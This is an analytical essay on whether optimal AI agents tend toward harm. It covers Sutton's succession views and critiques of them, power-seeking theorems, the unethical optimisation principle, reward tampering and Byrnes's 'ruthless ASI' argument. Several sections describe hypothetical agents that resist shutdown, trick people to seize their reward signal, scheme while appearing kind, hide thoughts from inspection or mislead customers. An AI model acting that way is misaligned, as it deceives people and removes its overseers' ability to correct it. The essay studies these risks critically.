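One possible source is a talk Sutton gave in Prague, followed by a discussion with the AI researcher Tomáš Mikolov. The hosts' own *prg.ai newsletter #46* (2024) places the event in the autumn of 2024, though some online listings date it to 2025. Krutský described the talk for the hosts in *Tomáš Mikolov in a conversation with Rich Sutton* and openly questioned several of its claims. He reports that Sutton called intelligence the ultimate good and said that superintelligent machines would be a nobler successor to inefficient humans. Krutský doesn't report Sutton calling evil optimal, and as a critical listener he would have had every reason to mention it. But his account is only a summary, so Sutton could still have said it.

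Sutton's other appearances don't supply a source either. In Toronto in 2023 he argued that people and AI could live together peacefully without sharing all their goals. The notes for *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place* (2024), his 79-minute interview with Daniel Faggella for The Trajectory, are too short to show what he said. In *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*, Patel asked him about AI taking over from humans, and Sutton said that any such change should be voluntary.

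Sutton might have used the phrase to describe what he thinks his opponents assume about AI. Someone might also have inferred it from his research, in which an agent aims to collect as much reward as possible. Both explanations are guesses, and without a recording the words can't reliably be attributed to him.

### Cooperation without central control

In the abstract of a February 2026 talk, *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) wrote that "the politics of AI parallels the politics of people". In both cases, he wants to avoid centralised control based on fear or safety and to seek "decentralized cooperation".

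Sutton had explained the parallel between controlling people and controlling AI the year before at a conference in Edmonton, according to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*. His examples of centralised control over people were tariffs, economic sanctions and calls to restrict speech. His examples for AI were letters calling for a pause, efforts to align AI with people's goals and limits on computing power. He found the arguments for both kinds of control "eerily similar" and thought fear drove them. He described decentralised cooperation as people or machines pursuing different goals to their mutual benefit, and said humans often "suck" at it.

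The fear behind a proposal is a poor guide to whether the proposal is right or wrong. Fear of fire led people to write building codes, and the codes are still a good idea. To show that a pause or a limit on computing power is a mistake, Sutton would have to show that the danger is small or that the measure would make things worse. BetaKit quotes him calling the concerns of AI "doomers" overblown, but the comparison with free speech doesn't establish that.

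His list also combines measures that need a central authority, such as a worldwide limit on computing power, with one that doesn't. Thousands of developers could each try to align their own AI with their own users' goals without a government telling them which goals to choose.

The comparison with free speech works best if AI systems have interests that deserve protection. Sutton thinks some eventually will. Rifat recounts in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that Sutton told the Toronto audience it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves, and that we might sometimes regard them more as citizens than as tools. He also thought it arrogant to assume that human goals are the best ones. He didn't want every system to have this freedom, and gave self-driving vehicles as an exception.

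Krutský asked his readers whether agents with different goals would really cooperate, or whether they might compete over scarce resources instead. Different goals can prevent conflict by making some trades possible, but they can also cause it. If one AI has spare storage and needs processing time, and another has spare processing time and needs storage, both gain from a swap. But an AI that wants to prove theorems and one that wants to forecast the weather could each use all the processors in the same data centre, even though their goals don't otherwise conflict. Two AIs that both wanted to cure malaria could share the processors more easily, because either one's success would satisfy them both.

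Human societies manage such conflicts partly through courts, police and enforceable contracts. A market can run without a planner and still depend on a government to punish theft. Someone in the Prague audience asked how unrestricted collaboration differs from anarchy. If the difference is that collaboration has rules, either some authority has to enforce them or the participants have to be able to punish cheats themselves.

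Sutton thinks AI systems could harm one another. He told Patel that an advanced AI might send copies of itself to learn about different subjects, then merge what they learned into its own mind. The returning material could contain viruses or "hidden goals", and might take over the AI that absorbed it. He expects such corruption to become a big concern. An AI facing this risk would have good reason to inspect what its partners sent, so even Sutton's decentralised world would need something like safety controls.

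If AI systems became independent citizens, as Sutton proposes, people would no longer decide which ones to copy. An AI that was good at acquiring computing power could make more copies of itself, whether it earned the power or stole it. Blind selection would then replace domestication, and even Boudry and Friederich expect AI to become selfish under blind selection. Sutton's cooperative society would need some way to stop AIs that steal from multiplying faster than those that trade.

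### Why he expects AI to succeed humans

Sutton's best-known claim about the long-term future is that humans will give way to more intelligent successors. He gave Patel a four-step argument:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single dominant point of view, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, and will go on to reach superintelligence.
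4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession is inevitable, either to digital intelligence or to humans augmented by AI, but accepts that the outcome could be good or bad. His argument doesn't depend on succession happening soon. BetaKit reports that he had earlier put the chance of something like human-level general AI at one in four by 2030 and one in two by 2040.

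The first step of Sutton's argument doesn't fully support his conclusion. Without a world government, it's hard to permanently stop everyone from building superintelligence, but countries can agree to restrict one technology without agreeing on how to run the world. Training the most powerful models also takes expensive chips that few companies make, so a handful of governments could at least delay it for a long time. According to Rifat, the Toronto panel broadly agreed that technological progress can look inevitable when it isn't, and that culture and individual decisions can change its course.

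The fourth step leaves out how the most intelligent beings would gain power. They could invent things that people want to buy, give such good advice that people leave decisions to them, or use fraud and violence. Sutton's argument covers all of these, so it implies neither that evil is optimal nor that the transition will be cooperative. The fourth step makes cooperation less reliable, because people who have lost most of their resources and power have less to offer and less ability to refuse a bad deal.

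In Toronto, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google said that people who worry about smarter beings exterminating less smart ones forget that the historical record contains "virtually zero instances of that". Sutton agreed, and said he wanted to find approaches that avoid dominance. But human hunters drove several species of large animal to extinction, as Boudry acknowledges in defending a similarly optimistic view. Most species that humans have wiped out were useful as food or lived where people wanted to farm, rather than being our enemies.

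### Should people welcome their successors?

Sutton separates the prediction that AI will succeed humans from the question of how to feel about it, and he encourages people to feel positive. One of his reasons is that humans have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, so building an intelligent machine would be a great success for science and the humanities.

He also takes what he calls the point of view of the universe, which he told Patel has four great stages: dust, stars, life and designed entities. Living things replicate without understanding how they work. Parents, for example, can have intelligent children without knowing how intelligence works. Designers understand their products and can change them deliberately. He suggests that in future AIs might design other AIs, and nothing would need to replicate.

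If he is right, AI would evolve very differently from bacteria or hens, but it might still be subject to natural selection. Lewontin's conditions require that offspring resemble their parents, and a designer can produce that resemblance on purpose. For example, an AI that values expansion might design a thousand successors that share that goal, while a contented one designs a single successor like itself. Expansionist goals would then spread even if no AI copied itself.

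Sutton thinks it is up to us whether we see AIs as our offspring or as strangers. Patel replied that calling them our descendants doesn't settle much, because the Nazis were human and we would still be alarmed to learn that the next generation would be Nazis. Sutton answered that most people already have little influence over who governs them or who controls nuclear weapons. He thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad", which makes him open to change. Patel pointed out that the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both changes, and that a Russian who disliked the tsar would still have wanted to know which kind of change was coming.

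Dissatisfaction with the present is a reason to want improvement, but it doesn't show that a particular change would be an improvement. An ordinary person has little control over a government, but governments still depend on people to work, pay taxes and serve in armies. AI systems that could do all of this for themselves might have much less reason to keep people alive and content.

Sutton told Patel that any such change should be voluntary. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that succession is inevitable. Individuals might be free to augment themselves or to hand their businesses to AI, but if succession is inevitable, those who object can't prevent it. At most, they could live as they please in a world that others control, if the successors were willing to let them.

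### Byrnes's criticism

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks Sutton gives no good reason to expect AIs to be willing to cooperate. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes quotes a talk in which Sutton asked why people worry about AIs that "don't even exist yet". Sutton suggested that people were treating AI as "the other" and assuming it would be terrible and refuse to cooperate.

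Byrnes replies that we can reason about machines before anyone builds them, and that Sutton does so himself. In the book chapter *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Sutton and the AI researcher David Silver predict that future agents will gain superhuman abilities by learning mostly from their own experience. If we can infer something about what those agents will be able to do from how they learn, we may also be able to infer something about what they will want.

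His historical example is the European arrival in the Americas. Europeans and Native Americans could both have gained from peaceful trade, but Europeans could gain even more by killing or enslaving people and taking their property, and many did. Native Americans who helped the Europeans or made alliances with them often suffered for it when the Europeans broke their treaties. Native Americans would have been right to worry about the Europeans even before the Europeans had done anything.

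The example shows that cooperation can benefit both sides and still benefit the stronger side less than conquest would, though it doesn't show that AIs will behave like conquerors. Sutton could answer that conquest is a kind of domination he opposes. But that would make decentralised cooperation his hope for how AIs will behave, and he would still need a reason to expect it from AIs that could gain more by force.

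Byrnes thinks that if AIs didn't kill us and take what we have, the reason would have to be that they cared about us. Working-age adults could band together to kill their pets and their frail, retired parents and take what they have, but they don't because they like having them around. An AI that cared about people in this way could be more productive than any human and still leave the world a good place for humans to live.

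Byrnes also accuses Sutton of presenting a false choice: either developers build superintelligence as fast as possible, even if humans may go extinct, or a permanent worldwide dictatorship prevents anyone from ever building it. Byrnes would add the option of working out how to make a superintelligent AI treat people well before building one. He admits that even a sound technical plan might fail if companies racing to build superintelligence ignored it.

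Sutton replied to him on X, and has also denied that he is "arguing in favor of human extinction". Byrnes thinks Sutton is mistaken rather than malicious. On this reading, Sutton thinks extinction would be bad, but would rather risk it than accept the dictatorship.

Patel later put a milder version of the same proposal to Sutton. He said parents try to give their children good values without planning their whole lives, and developers could do the same for AI. Sutton asked whether there are any values that everyone can agree on. Patel didn't think so, but said we can still teach children to be honest and to refuse to take part in something harmful. Sutton then accepted that people try to pass on general principles, and proposed that change should be voluntary.

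This answer brings Sutton closer to his critics than his speeches about control suggest. Respect for other people's choices is a value. When an AI can override a refusal, change stays voluntary only if the AI accepts the refusal or something else can restrain it. Sutton's own principle therefore gives developers a reason to work on alignment, even though he had listed alignment among the calls for centralised control.

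### Does maximising reward make an agent ruthless?

Sutton's research is the most plausible reason to attribute the opposite view to him. He told Patel that in reinforcement learning "the right thing to do is the thing that gets you reward". In Prague he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals by adapting behaviour. A reader could combine these statements into an argument that evil is optimal:

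- A more intelligent agent is better at getting reward.
- Harming people sometimes brings more reward than helping them.
- The right action is whichever one brings the most reward.
- The most intelligent agent will therefore harm people, and will be right to do so.

The last line confuses two meanings of "right". Sutton was explaining that he thinks language models lack a way to find out from experience whether what they said was a good thing to say. In his sense, an action is right if it serves the agent's goal, as a chess move is right if it helps to win the game. An action can be right in this sense even if the goal is bad, as when a burglar chooses the right tool for opening a safe.

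Even without the moral confusion, the conclusion doesn't follow for every agent, because the second line is true only for some rewards and environments. Suppose an AI agent runs a shop. It can sell £80 of goods a day honestly, or £100 by misleading customers, six of whom will complain. If its reward is the value of its sales, misleading customers is the optimal policy. If each complaint subtracts 5 from the reward, misleading customers yields 100 − 30 = 70 and honesty yields 80, so an equally intelligent agent would be honest.

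In a passage that Byrnes quotes from their chapter, Silver and Sutton similarly propose a reward that adapts to what a user wants. Someone who asks an AI to improve their fitness might set up a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user could then report how satisfied they were, and the system would adjust the reward to correct mistakes. They say the aim is an AI that people can reliably steer towards whatever behaviour they want. This is very different from believing that the best agent is an evil one, and it fits poorly with Sutton's suggestion elsewhere that AI need not share human goals.

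Still, reward maximisation gives no general support to Sutton's hopes for cooperation. If the shop's agent could block the complaints form, it could mislead customers, receive no complaints and earn the full 100. The optimal policy would have changed again, without making customers any happier. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* describes Oak Lab, a company Sutton has cofounded to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience rather than from people. Such an agent might keep looking for opportunities like this after its release.

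In Prague, Sutton told a questioner that more intelligent agents would be more objective than us, regardless of who created them. An objective agent might well predict more accurately what would happen if it blocked the form, but its goal would determine whether it left the form open. Byrnes argues that every reward of the type Silver and Sutton describe would leave a sufficiently capable agent indifferent to the people it served.

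## Are optimal agents harmful? The formal arguments

A policy is optimal only for a particular reward and environment, so optimality alone doesn't make an agent good or evil. An optimal agent rewarded for acting like a devoted nurse will do so, and one rewarded for acting like a poisoner will poison people if it can.

Most serious pessimists accept this. They argue that harmful behaviour increases an agent's reward under most reward functions, or at least under those developers are likely to write.

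### Different goals, same means

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that almost any sufficiently advanced AI would try to protect itself, keep its goals from changing and acquire resources, unless its designers took special care. One of his examples was a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It has a reason to resist being switched off, because it could then play no more chess.

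Bostrom gave the thesis of instrumental convergence its standard form. He argued that some means raise the chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. An agent that counts grains of sand and one that looks for a cure for malaria would both benefit from more computers, although their goals have nothing in common.

A result that holds for a wide range of goals can still have exceptions. An agent that has to deliver one letter by noon would gain little from an army. An agent with a more ambitious goal may still lose more than it gains by fighting for resources, or may be able to buy them from willing sellers.

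The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are easy to run together:

1. Power would help agents to achieve many different goals.
2. Many intelligent agents would pursue power.
3. Many would pursue so much of it that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose control.

Bostrom's definition moves from the first claim to the second, but a catastrophe requires the third. Thorstad points out that money would help him with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent with a single narrow reward has none of these other concerns. How far the first claim supports the third therefore depends on what else the agent values.

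### Counting the rewards that favour staying on

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, imagined an agent that turns the whole planet into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. AI helped to prove the hypothesis in November 2026 without doing this, so the goal doesn't require a takeover. Minsky was worried about an agent with far more power than that AI and no other goal.

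Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, set out to replace such stories with a theorem. In a simplified version of their main example, a robot can shut itself down, enter a left-hand room or enter a right-hand room, and it can't reverse its choice. The left-hand room has one place where it can stay forever, and the right-hand room has two. The robot is perfectly patient, which means that its goal is to maximise its average reward over unlimited time, so rewards collected on the way make no difference.

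Now give the four resting places (off, left, right A and right B) rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in any order. There are 24 ways to do this:

| Place with the highest reward | Number of reward functions | Optimal first move |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 6 | Shut down |
| Left | 6 | Go left |
| Right A or right B | 12 | Go right |

Three-quarters of the reward functions make it optimal to stay on, and going right is optimal twice as often as going left. None of these functions rewards survival or power directly. The robot stays on because the place with the highest reward is usually one it can reach only by staying on.

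In the proof, swapping the reward for being off with the reward for right A turns any reward function that favours shutdown into one that favours going right. Each reward function that favours shutdown produces a different one that favours going right, so shutdown can't be optimal more often than going right.

Turner and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose one set of long-run possibilities contains a relabelled copy of another, and neither overlaps with the remaining possibilities. Then, for any reward function, consider its permutations, which assign the same rewards to different states. At least as many of them make the larger set optimal as make the smaller one optimal. Shutdown is usually a single state that the agent can never leave, so perfectly patient agents tend to avoid it.

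They also define power, as the value that an agent can expect to get from a state, averaged over many possible rewards:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average, over rewards R, of (V\*(s) − R(s))

V\*(s) is the value of following the optimal policy for R, starting from state s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't affect that reward. The fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, a robot that is off has a power of 1/2, because it only gets that one state's reward, which averages 1/2. A robot that can choose freely between two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such rewards. Power in this sense means having good options, whether or not the agent controls anybody.

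Shutdown tends to be optimal for even fewer reward functions when an agent has more alternatives. The original theorem guarantees that at least half of the permutations favour avoiding shutdown in the paper's example. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) raised this bound to three-quarters. It suggests that in Pac-Man, where a living player can reach thousands of outcomes, perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it optimal to die immediately.

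These results rest on several assumptions:

- The world has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in.
- The agent follows an optimal policy, which real systems rarely do in complicated environments.
- For the shutdown result, the agent is perfectly patient. If the robot cared only about its very next reward, the number of places beyond each door wouldn't matter.
- Every permutation of the rewards counts equally.

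Turner and colleagues acknowledge that developers try to choose good rewards, so some permutations are much more likely than others. They expect their main conclusions to extend to more realistic settings, but they haven't proved it. They also describe an environment in which seeking power is suboptimal under most rewards. This can happen because they measure power as an average, which a few very large payoffs can raise.

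Keeping options open can also prevent damage. An agent that breaks a vase can't make it unbroken again, so the same mathematics suggests that optimal policies tend not to break it straight away.

### What survives Thorstad's objections

Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient optimal agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else. Thorstad objects that predicting catastrophe requires this conjecture, which the theorem doesn't establish. An agent could resist shutdown to keep saving whales. Taking power from people might even reduce an agent's options, because it would leave fewer agents to deal with.

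His next objection is that the count depends on how we describe the world. Suppose we replace the robot's single "off" state with a sealed region called Dreamland, where the robot can move freely among many harmless states, such as counting different kinds of sheep, but can never leave. With ten dream states in the earlier example, there are thirteen resting places, and the best one is in Dreamland for 10/13 (77%) of the reward functions. Most agents would then choose to enter Dreamland, by the same reasoning that showed most agents avoiding shutdown.

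Thorstad sees a dilemma here. If agents would enter Dreamland, developers have an easy way to make them harmless. But if a sophisticated agent would regard all the dreams as much the same, we can infer little about what it will do from the number of states.

The second option is more plausible, and it seriously weakens the counting argument. But Dreamland isn't a practical solution either. Russell's coffee-fetching robot, for example, would stay out because there is no coffee there.

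Thorstad also argues that the possibility of permuting someone's values doesn't motivate that person to act differently. Suppose he can help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two numbers produces someone who prefers robbery, but this doesn't make Thorstad likely to rob her. Adding blackmail and murder as options would increase the number of permutations that favour a crime, but he still wouldn't be tempted to commit one. To predict what an AI will value, we need to know how developers trained it.

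Thorstad made related points in an earlier version of the paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), where he complains that the theorems describe agents wise enough to defeat humanity but too foolish to understand why they shouldn't. In the later version, he tests Russell's thought experiment about a superintelligent AI that gives everyone tumours because that is the fastest way to test cancer drugs. Thorstad told the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was such an AI and asked whether it would do this. GPT-4o answered that it would not, because its goal would be to save lives and reduce suffering.

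The answer is good evidence that language models understand the moral objection, but weaker evidence about what an agent would do after intensive training on a reward that measured only cures.

Thorstad is right that the theorem can't give the probability that a real AI will resist shutdown. But we can assess a particular agent without counting permutations. Russell's robot gets no reward while it is off, so its optimal policy will include resisting shutdown unless resisting loses it more reward than it gains. Designers can change this incentive, but they have to do so deliberately.

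Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reaches a similar middle position. He finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but thinks it may not predict much, because we can't always tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its goals. For example, a telescope gives more power than a lorry to an agent that studies stars, but less to one that delivers furniture. Tarsney thinks the idea predicts more for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, since control over everything would include both the telescope and the lorry.

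An earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, which Thorstad also examines, connects power more directly to harm. It divides the universe into regions, and an agent can move resources from one to another. If the agent doesn't care about a region, it will strip that region whenever doing so helps it achieve more elsewhere. Caring a little about the region doesn't protect it much. For example, the agent will take the region's resources if they would earn it 100 points elsewhere and the worst possible outcome in the region would lose it only 30.

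Thorstad replies that this is no surprise, since he grinds coffee beans every morning without considering their welfare. He adds that designers could give the human region a very high weight, which would lead the agent to bring resources into it. Both points are fair, since the model shows how much an indifferent agent could take from people but doesn't show that developers will build one.

### How a search can favour unethical strategies

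The way an agent looks for plans can be dangerous too. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* tells a cautionary tale about a language model with no desires or long-term plans. A user who needs paperclips by tomorrow asks the model for a better idea than buying them online. The model replies with a short program that would ask the model for ideas, have it write code for each one, and run the code. In the story, if the user ran the program, it might grow into a self-improving system that pursued paperclips regardless of the harm. That ending assumes much of what is in dispute, but the model needs no hidden motive to suggest the program, because building an agent can be a good answer to the user's question.

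Beale, Battey and colleagues (2019), in *An Unethical Optimization Principle*, analyse the effect of searching mathematically. They imagine an insurance company whose AI chooses how to set prices. Some of the available strategies exploit customers' psychology or their reluctance to shop around. Beale and colleagues call a strategy unethical if people who found out about it might impose a penalty, such as a fine or a boycott. The AI doesn't know about the penalties. For each strategy s:

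T(s) = A(s) − C(s) + Q(s)

T is the true return, allowing for risk. A is the return the AI estimates, C is the expected cost of penalties, and Q covers the AI's other errors. The AI picks the strategy with the highest A.

If ethical and unethical strategies have similar true returns on average, the AI must estimate higher average returns for the unethical ones, because its estimates leave out C. If C differs between unethical strategies, their estimated returns will also vary more. Both effects make unethical strategies more likely to reach the top of the list.

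To measure the result, let η be the share of strategies that are unethical and p the probability that the AI picks one of them. The unethical odds ratio, written Υ (upsilon), is:

Υ = (p / (1 − p)) ÷ (η / (1 − η))

When Υ is 1, the AI is no more likely to pick an unethical strategy than if it chose at random. If Υ is 10 and 5% of strategies are unethical, the AI picks an unethical one about 35% of the time.

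A simple case shows where the ratio comes from. Suppose that the share of ethical strategies with a return above x is x^−ν. This is a Pareto distribution, in which a smaller ν gives a fatter tail, meaning that extreme returns are more common. Suppose that unethical returns follow the same pattern, but each is larger by a factor of 1 + g. An unethical strategy then exceeds x if its return before this boost exceeds x / (1 + g), so the share that exceeds x is (1 + g)^ν × x^−ν. Among strategies above any high value of x, the odds of finding an unethical one are therefore:

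(η / (1 − η)) × (1 + g)^ν

An AI that maximises returns picks the strategy with the highest return, so as the number of strategies grows, Υ approaches (1 + g)^ν. If ν is 7 and unethical returns are 50% larger (g = 0.5), Υ is about 17, and an AI for which 5% of the available strategies are unethical picks an unethical one 47% of the time. If unethical returns are only 5% larger, Υ is about 1.4 and the AI picks an unethical strategy 7% of the time.

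The problem is worse when returns have thin tails, as in the normal distribution (bell curve). Very high returns are then so rare that even a small advantage in average return makes them much more likely. Suppose that unethical returns average half a standard deviation more than ethical ones. An unethical strategy is then about 3 times as likely as an ethical one to score at least two standard deviations above the ethical average, and about 7 times as likely to score at least four above it. The more strategies the AI searches, the higher the winning score will be and the more the advantage counts. In an unlimited search, the AI would almost certainly pick an unethical strategy, however few there were.

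With a fat tail, a few strategies do so much better than all the others that a modest advantage less often decides which comes first. Beale and colleagues compared the two cases by simulating searches through 10,000 strategies, of which 10% were unethical. The fat-tailed case used Student's t distribution with 12 degrees of freedom, whose tail is only moderately fat:

| Advantage of unethical strategies | AI picks one, thin tail | AI picks one, fat tail |
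|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| Average return higher by 0.5 | 41% | 20% |
| Returns 20% more variable | 54% | 34% |
| Both | 87% | 50% |

In the bottom row, Υ is about 59 for the thin tail and 9 for the fat one. This protection from fat tails assumes that ethical and unethical returns have equally fat ones. If fraud, for example, occasionally makes more money than any honest plan could, a large enough search will almost always end in fraud. A large search will favour honest plans if honest inventions have the fatter tail.

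The principle assumes that unethical strategies look more profitable and that the AI ignores the penalties, but not that the AI has bad motives. Its definition of "unethical" is narrow, since a strategy that secretly harms strangers counts as ethical if nobody will ever penalise it. However, some of the strategies the AI picks would turn out badly for its owner. Beale and colleagues cite an estimate that banks have paid over $276 billion in penalties for misconduct, most of which was presumably profitable until somebody noticed it.

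Companies can use the same mathematics to find unethical strategies. In the simulation with thin tails and both advantages, 39% of the 200 highest-scoring strategies were unethical, compared with 10% overall. Inspecting the top of the list is therefore much more efficient than inspecting at random. Beale and colleagues also suggest changing the search so that it explicitly rejects unethical outcomes.

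### Would an advanced agent seize its own reward?

Penalties can fix a reward that leaves something out, but Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that even a perfect measure of human welfare wouldn't be enough. This paper is the research behind the warning in The Conversation about agents that control their own feedback.

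They imagine a magic box that displays a number from 0 to 1, correctly reporting how good the state of the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. The agent's experience so far fits two hypotheses equally well: its reward is the number on the box, or its reward is whatever number the camera sees. The argument makes six assumptions:

1. The agent is at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about its environment, so it will think of the camera hypothesis.
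2. It plans rationally when it is uncertain, weighing what it could learn from an experiment against the cost.
3. It has no strong initial bias towards the box hypothesis.
4. The experiment is cheap. The agent could hold a card with the number 1 on it in front of the camera and see what reward arrives.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with a wide enough range of actions can probably manage it.
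6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat less capable opponents in a contest, if winning is possible.

The first four assumptions lead the agent to try the experiment. Suppose it earns 0.6 a day by improving the world, expects to run for 1,000 days, and gives the camera hypothesis a 1% chance. It loses at most 0.6 by spending a day on the experiment. If the camera hypothesis is true, the card will earn it an extra 0.4 on every later day, or about 400 altogether. A 1% chance of 400 is worth 4, so the experiment is worthwhile. The agent then discovers that the card works.

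Under the fifth assumption, the agent could probably find a way to keep the card in place. Even an agent that can only send messages might persuade or trick people into helping it. People would try to take back control of the reward, and under the sixth assumption they would probably lose.

An agent that already receives the highest possible reward can still have a reason to hurt people, because somebody might remove the card tomorrow. As long as more energy and stronger defences make that even slightly less likely, the agent can always use more of them, and it will eventually compete with people for the energy they need to grow food.

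If all six assumptions hold, the conclusion is hard to avoid. The third is open to doubt for an AI that has learned from human writing, which might strongly favour the interpretation that people intended. The argument also depends on the agent's goal being reward itself, which training doesn't always produce. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and came to value the keys too. In places with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. An agent like this has the wrong goal but might have no interest in a card that says 1.

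The argument also depends on the agent's patience, because if the agent in the example cared only about today's reward, future gains would not justify the experiment. Cohen and colleagues therefore see some promise in agents that violate their assumptions, such as those that plan only for the short term or imitate people. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face suggest that capable systems will sometimes investigate how people score them, but they don't show that an agent would fight humanity to control the scoring.

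### Byrnes's argument that superintelligence will be ruthless

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Steven Byrnes (2026) predicts that artificial superintelligence (ASI) will lie, cheat and steal whenever doing so benefits it, with "callous indifference" to whether anyone lives or dies, unless researchers invent a way to prevent it. He bases this prediction on how an AI could become superintelligent.

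He starts with an AI that could build innovative companies or invent new sciences without human help. An AI that acted at random would almost never do these things, so something must explain how it finds the right actions. Byrnes thinks that only two explanations work in practice:

- **Consequentialism.** The AI wants certain things to happen and searches for actions that will bring them about. Reinforcement learning and planning algorithms work in this way.
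- **Imitation.** The AI predicts what a skilled person would do and then does it.

A consequentialist search looks for any action that achieves its goal, including ones its designers would hate. If the goal is to make someone happy, forcibly drugging that person may score well. A rule against lying works only as a rule against getting caught. Byrnes says that researchers who worked with these algorithms before language models became dominant know this from experience. In a small example Thorstad cites, an agent that had to minimise the number of dry tomatoes it could see learned to put a bucket over its head.

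Byrnes exempts present language models because he thinks their abilities come almost entirely from imitating human writing, and most of the humans they imitate aren't ruthless. He and Thorstad therefore agree about GPT-4o, which refuses to give people tumours, but disagree about whether the systems that could threaten humanity will resemble it.

Humans are a harder case for Byrnes, because he thinks our brains do learn by reinforcement and planning. His explanation is that evolution gave us an unusual reward function that includes social instincts. He expects that over 90% of mothers would comfort a dying daughter even if they were alone with her in a house cut off by snow and nobody would ever know how they behaved. He takes this as evidence that people care about one another for its own sake. However, no one knows how to write a reward function that would have the same effect on an AI.

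Better language models don't reassure him. He argues that if they keep relying on imitation, they will never get far enough beyond human knowledge to become superintelligent, and developers will eventually turn to another kind of AI that can. If developers do find a way to make language models superintelligent, he thinks they will have to add the full power of consequentialism, which will also make the models ruthless.

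To illustrate going beyond human knowledge, Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans in a similar position invented writing, science and industry, but he thinks today's language models couldn't do anything comparable. To succeed, he thinks, they would have to choose which new ideas to keep based on whether those ideas served some objective. Over the centuries, this objective would replace whatever the models had learned from people.

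He published this in February 2026. AI has since contributed to mathematical results that no human had reached, which makes it riskier to predict what present methods can't do. Still, these results are much less than a whole civilisation's discoveries, and if reinforcement learning supplied the crucial ability, the second half of his argument would apply.

### Replies to Byrnes

Several commenters on the essay made versions of the most promising reply, which is that an AI could begin by imitating people and then use the values it had picked up to guide its later learning. People similarly interpret new experiences in light of what they already care about. One commenter proposed that developers keep training an AI's character as it learns, and thought it more likely than not that human-level AI would stay nice. Byrnes doubts that this would work if the AI kept learning without limit or human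 input, and nobody has tested an AI under those conditions. His argument is much weaker for a system that people continue to supervise and correct.

Another commenter questioned whether ruthlessness would succeed even in training. Someone who exploited friends whenever it seemed safe would have to pretend constantly, and people are good at noticing pretence. Humans evolved under this scrutiny, and most of us became reasonably decent. Developers can watch an AI more closely than friends watch one another, and may eventually be able to inspect its thoughts.

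Byrnes answers that a sufficiently intelligent ruthless agent could act like Hume's sensible knave, copying a kind agent for as long as that served its goals. He also expects that inspecting an AI's thoughts would reveal scheming but not cure it, because retraining from scratch would produce another schemer and penalising the suspicious thoughts would teach the AI to hide them. This is a good reason to be careful about how developers use inspection in training. But an inspection that reliably revealed scheming would still be valuable, because developers could refuse to release the system.

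A more technical reply is that a planner chooses between actions using its own internal estimates of how good the results will be, and those estimates could include concepts such as honesty and keeping promises. The commenter who suggested this also identified the main difficulty, which is that a powerful search may find plans that score highly for "honesty" because the AI's concept of honesty is flawed. An AI that chose plans because of errors in its own concepts would often fail at practical tasks too, so developers have a commercial reason to work on the problem.

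Byrnes works on the problem himself and takes human kindness as a sign that a solution probably exists. He has said he would be surprised if a company trained an AI by reinforcement learning alone, without first having it imitate people, and the AI turned out not to be ruthless. He didn't promise to change his mind if that happened, but it would be much better evidence against his theory than the good behaviour of a language model, which his theory already predicts.

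Ruthless AIs might also do a lot of damage without taking over. One commenter suggested that people and other AIs would recognise them and refuse to deal with them, leaving them weaker than a coalition whose members could trust one another. Byrnes replied that he expects every superintelligence to be ruthless, so there would be no kinder ones to form the coalition. He added that a clever ruthless AI would cooperate whenever that benefited it, unless others could read its mind. If he is right, people could get good behaviour even from an AI that cared nothing for them, but only while they could make cooperation advantageous to it.

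## When cooperation beats exploitation in repeated games

Game theory gives fairly exact conditions under which cooperation is worthwhile in repeated interactions between two agents, even for a ruthless agent. These conditions depend mostly on the continuation probability, δ, the chance that two agents who have just interacted will interact again.

The two AI agents that share a computing cluster each receive a payoff of T = 5 for defecting alone, R = 3 for mutual cooperation, P = 1 for mutual defection and S = 0 for cooperating alone. In the repeated game, they may meet again, and B cooperates until A defects, then defects for good.

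If A always cooperates, it gets R now, R again with probability δ, R a third time with probability δ², and so on. The total is R / (1 − δ). If A defects, it gets T once and P in every later round, for a total of T + δP / (1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

R / (1 − δ) ≥ T + δP / (1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With these payoffs the threshold is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1), or one half.

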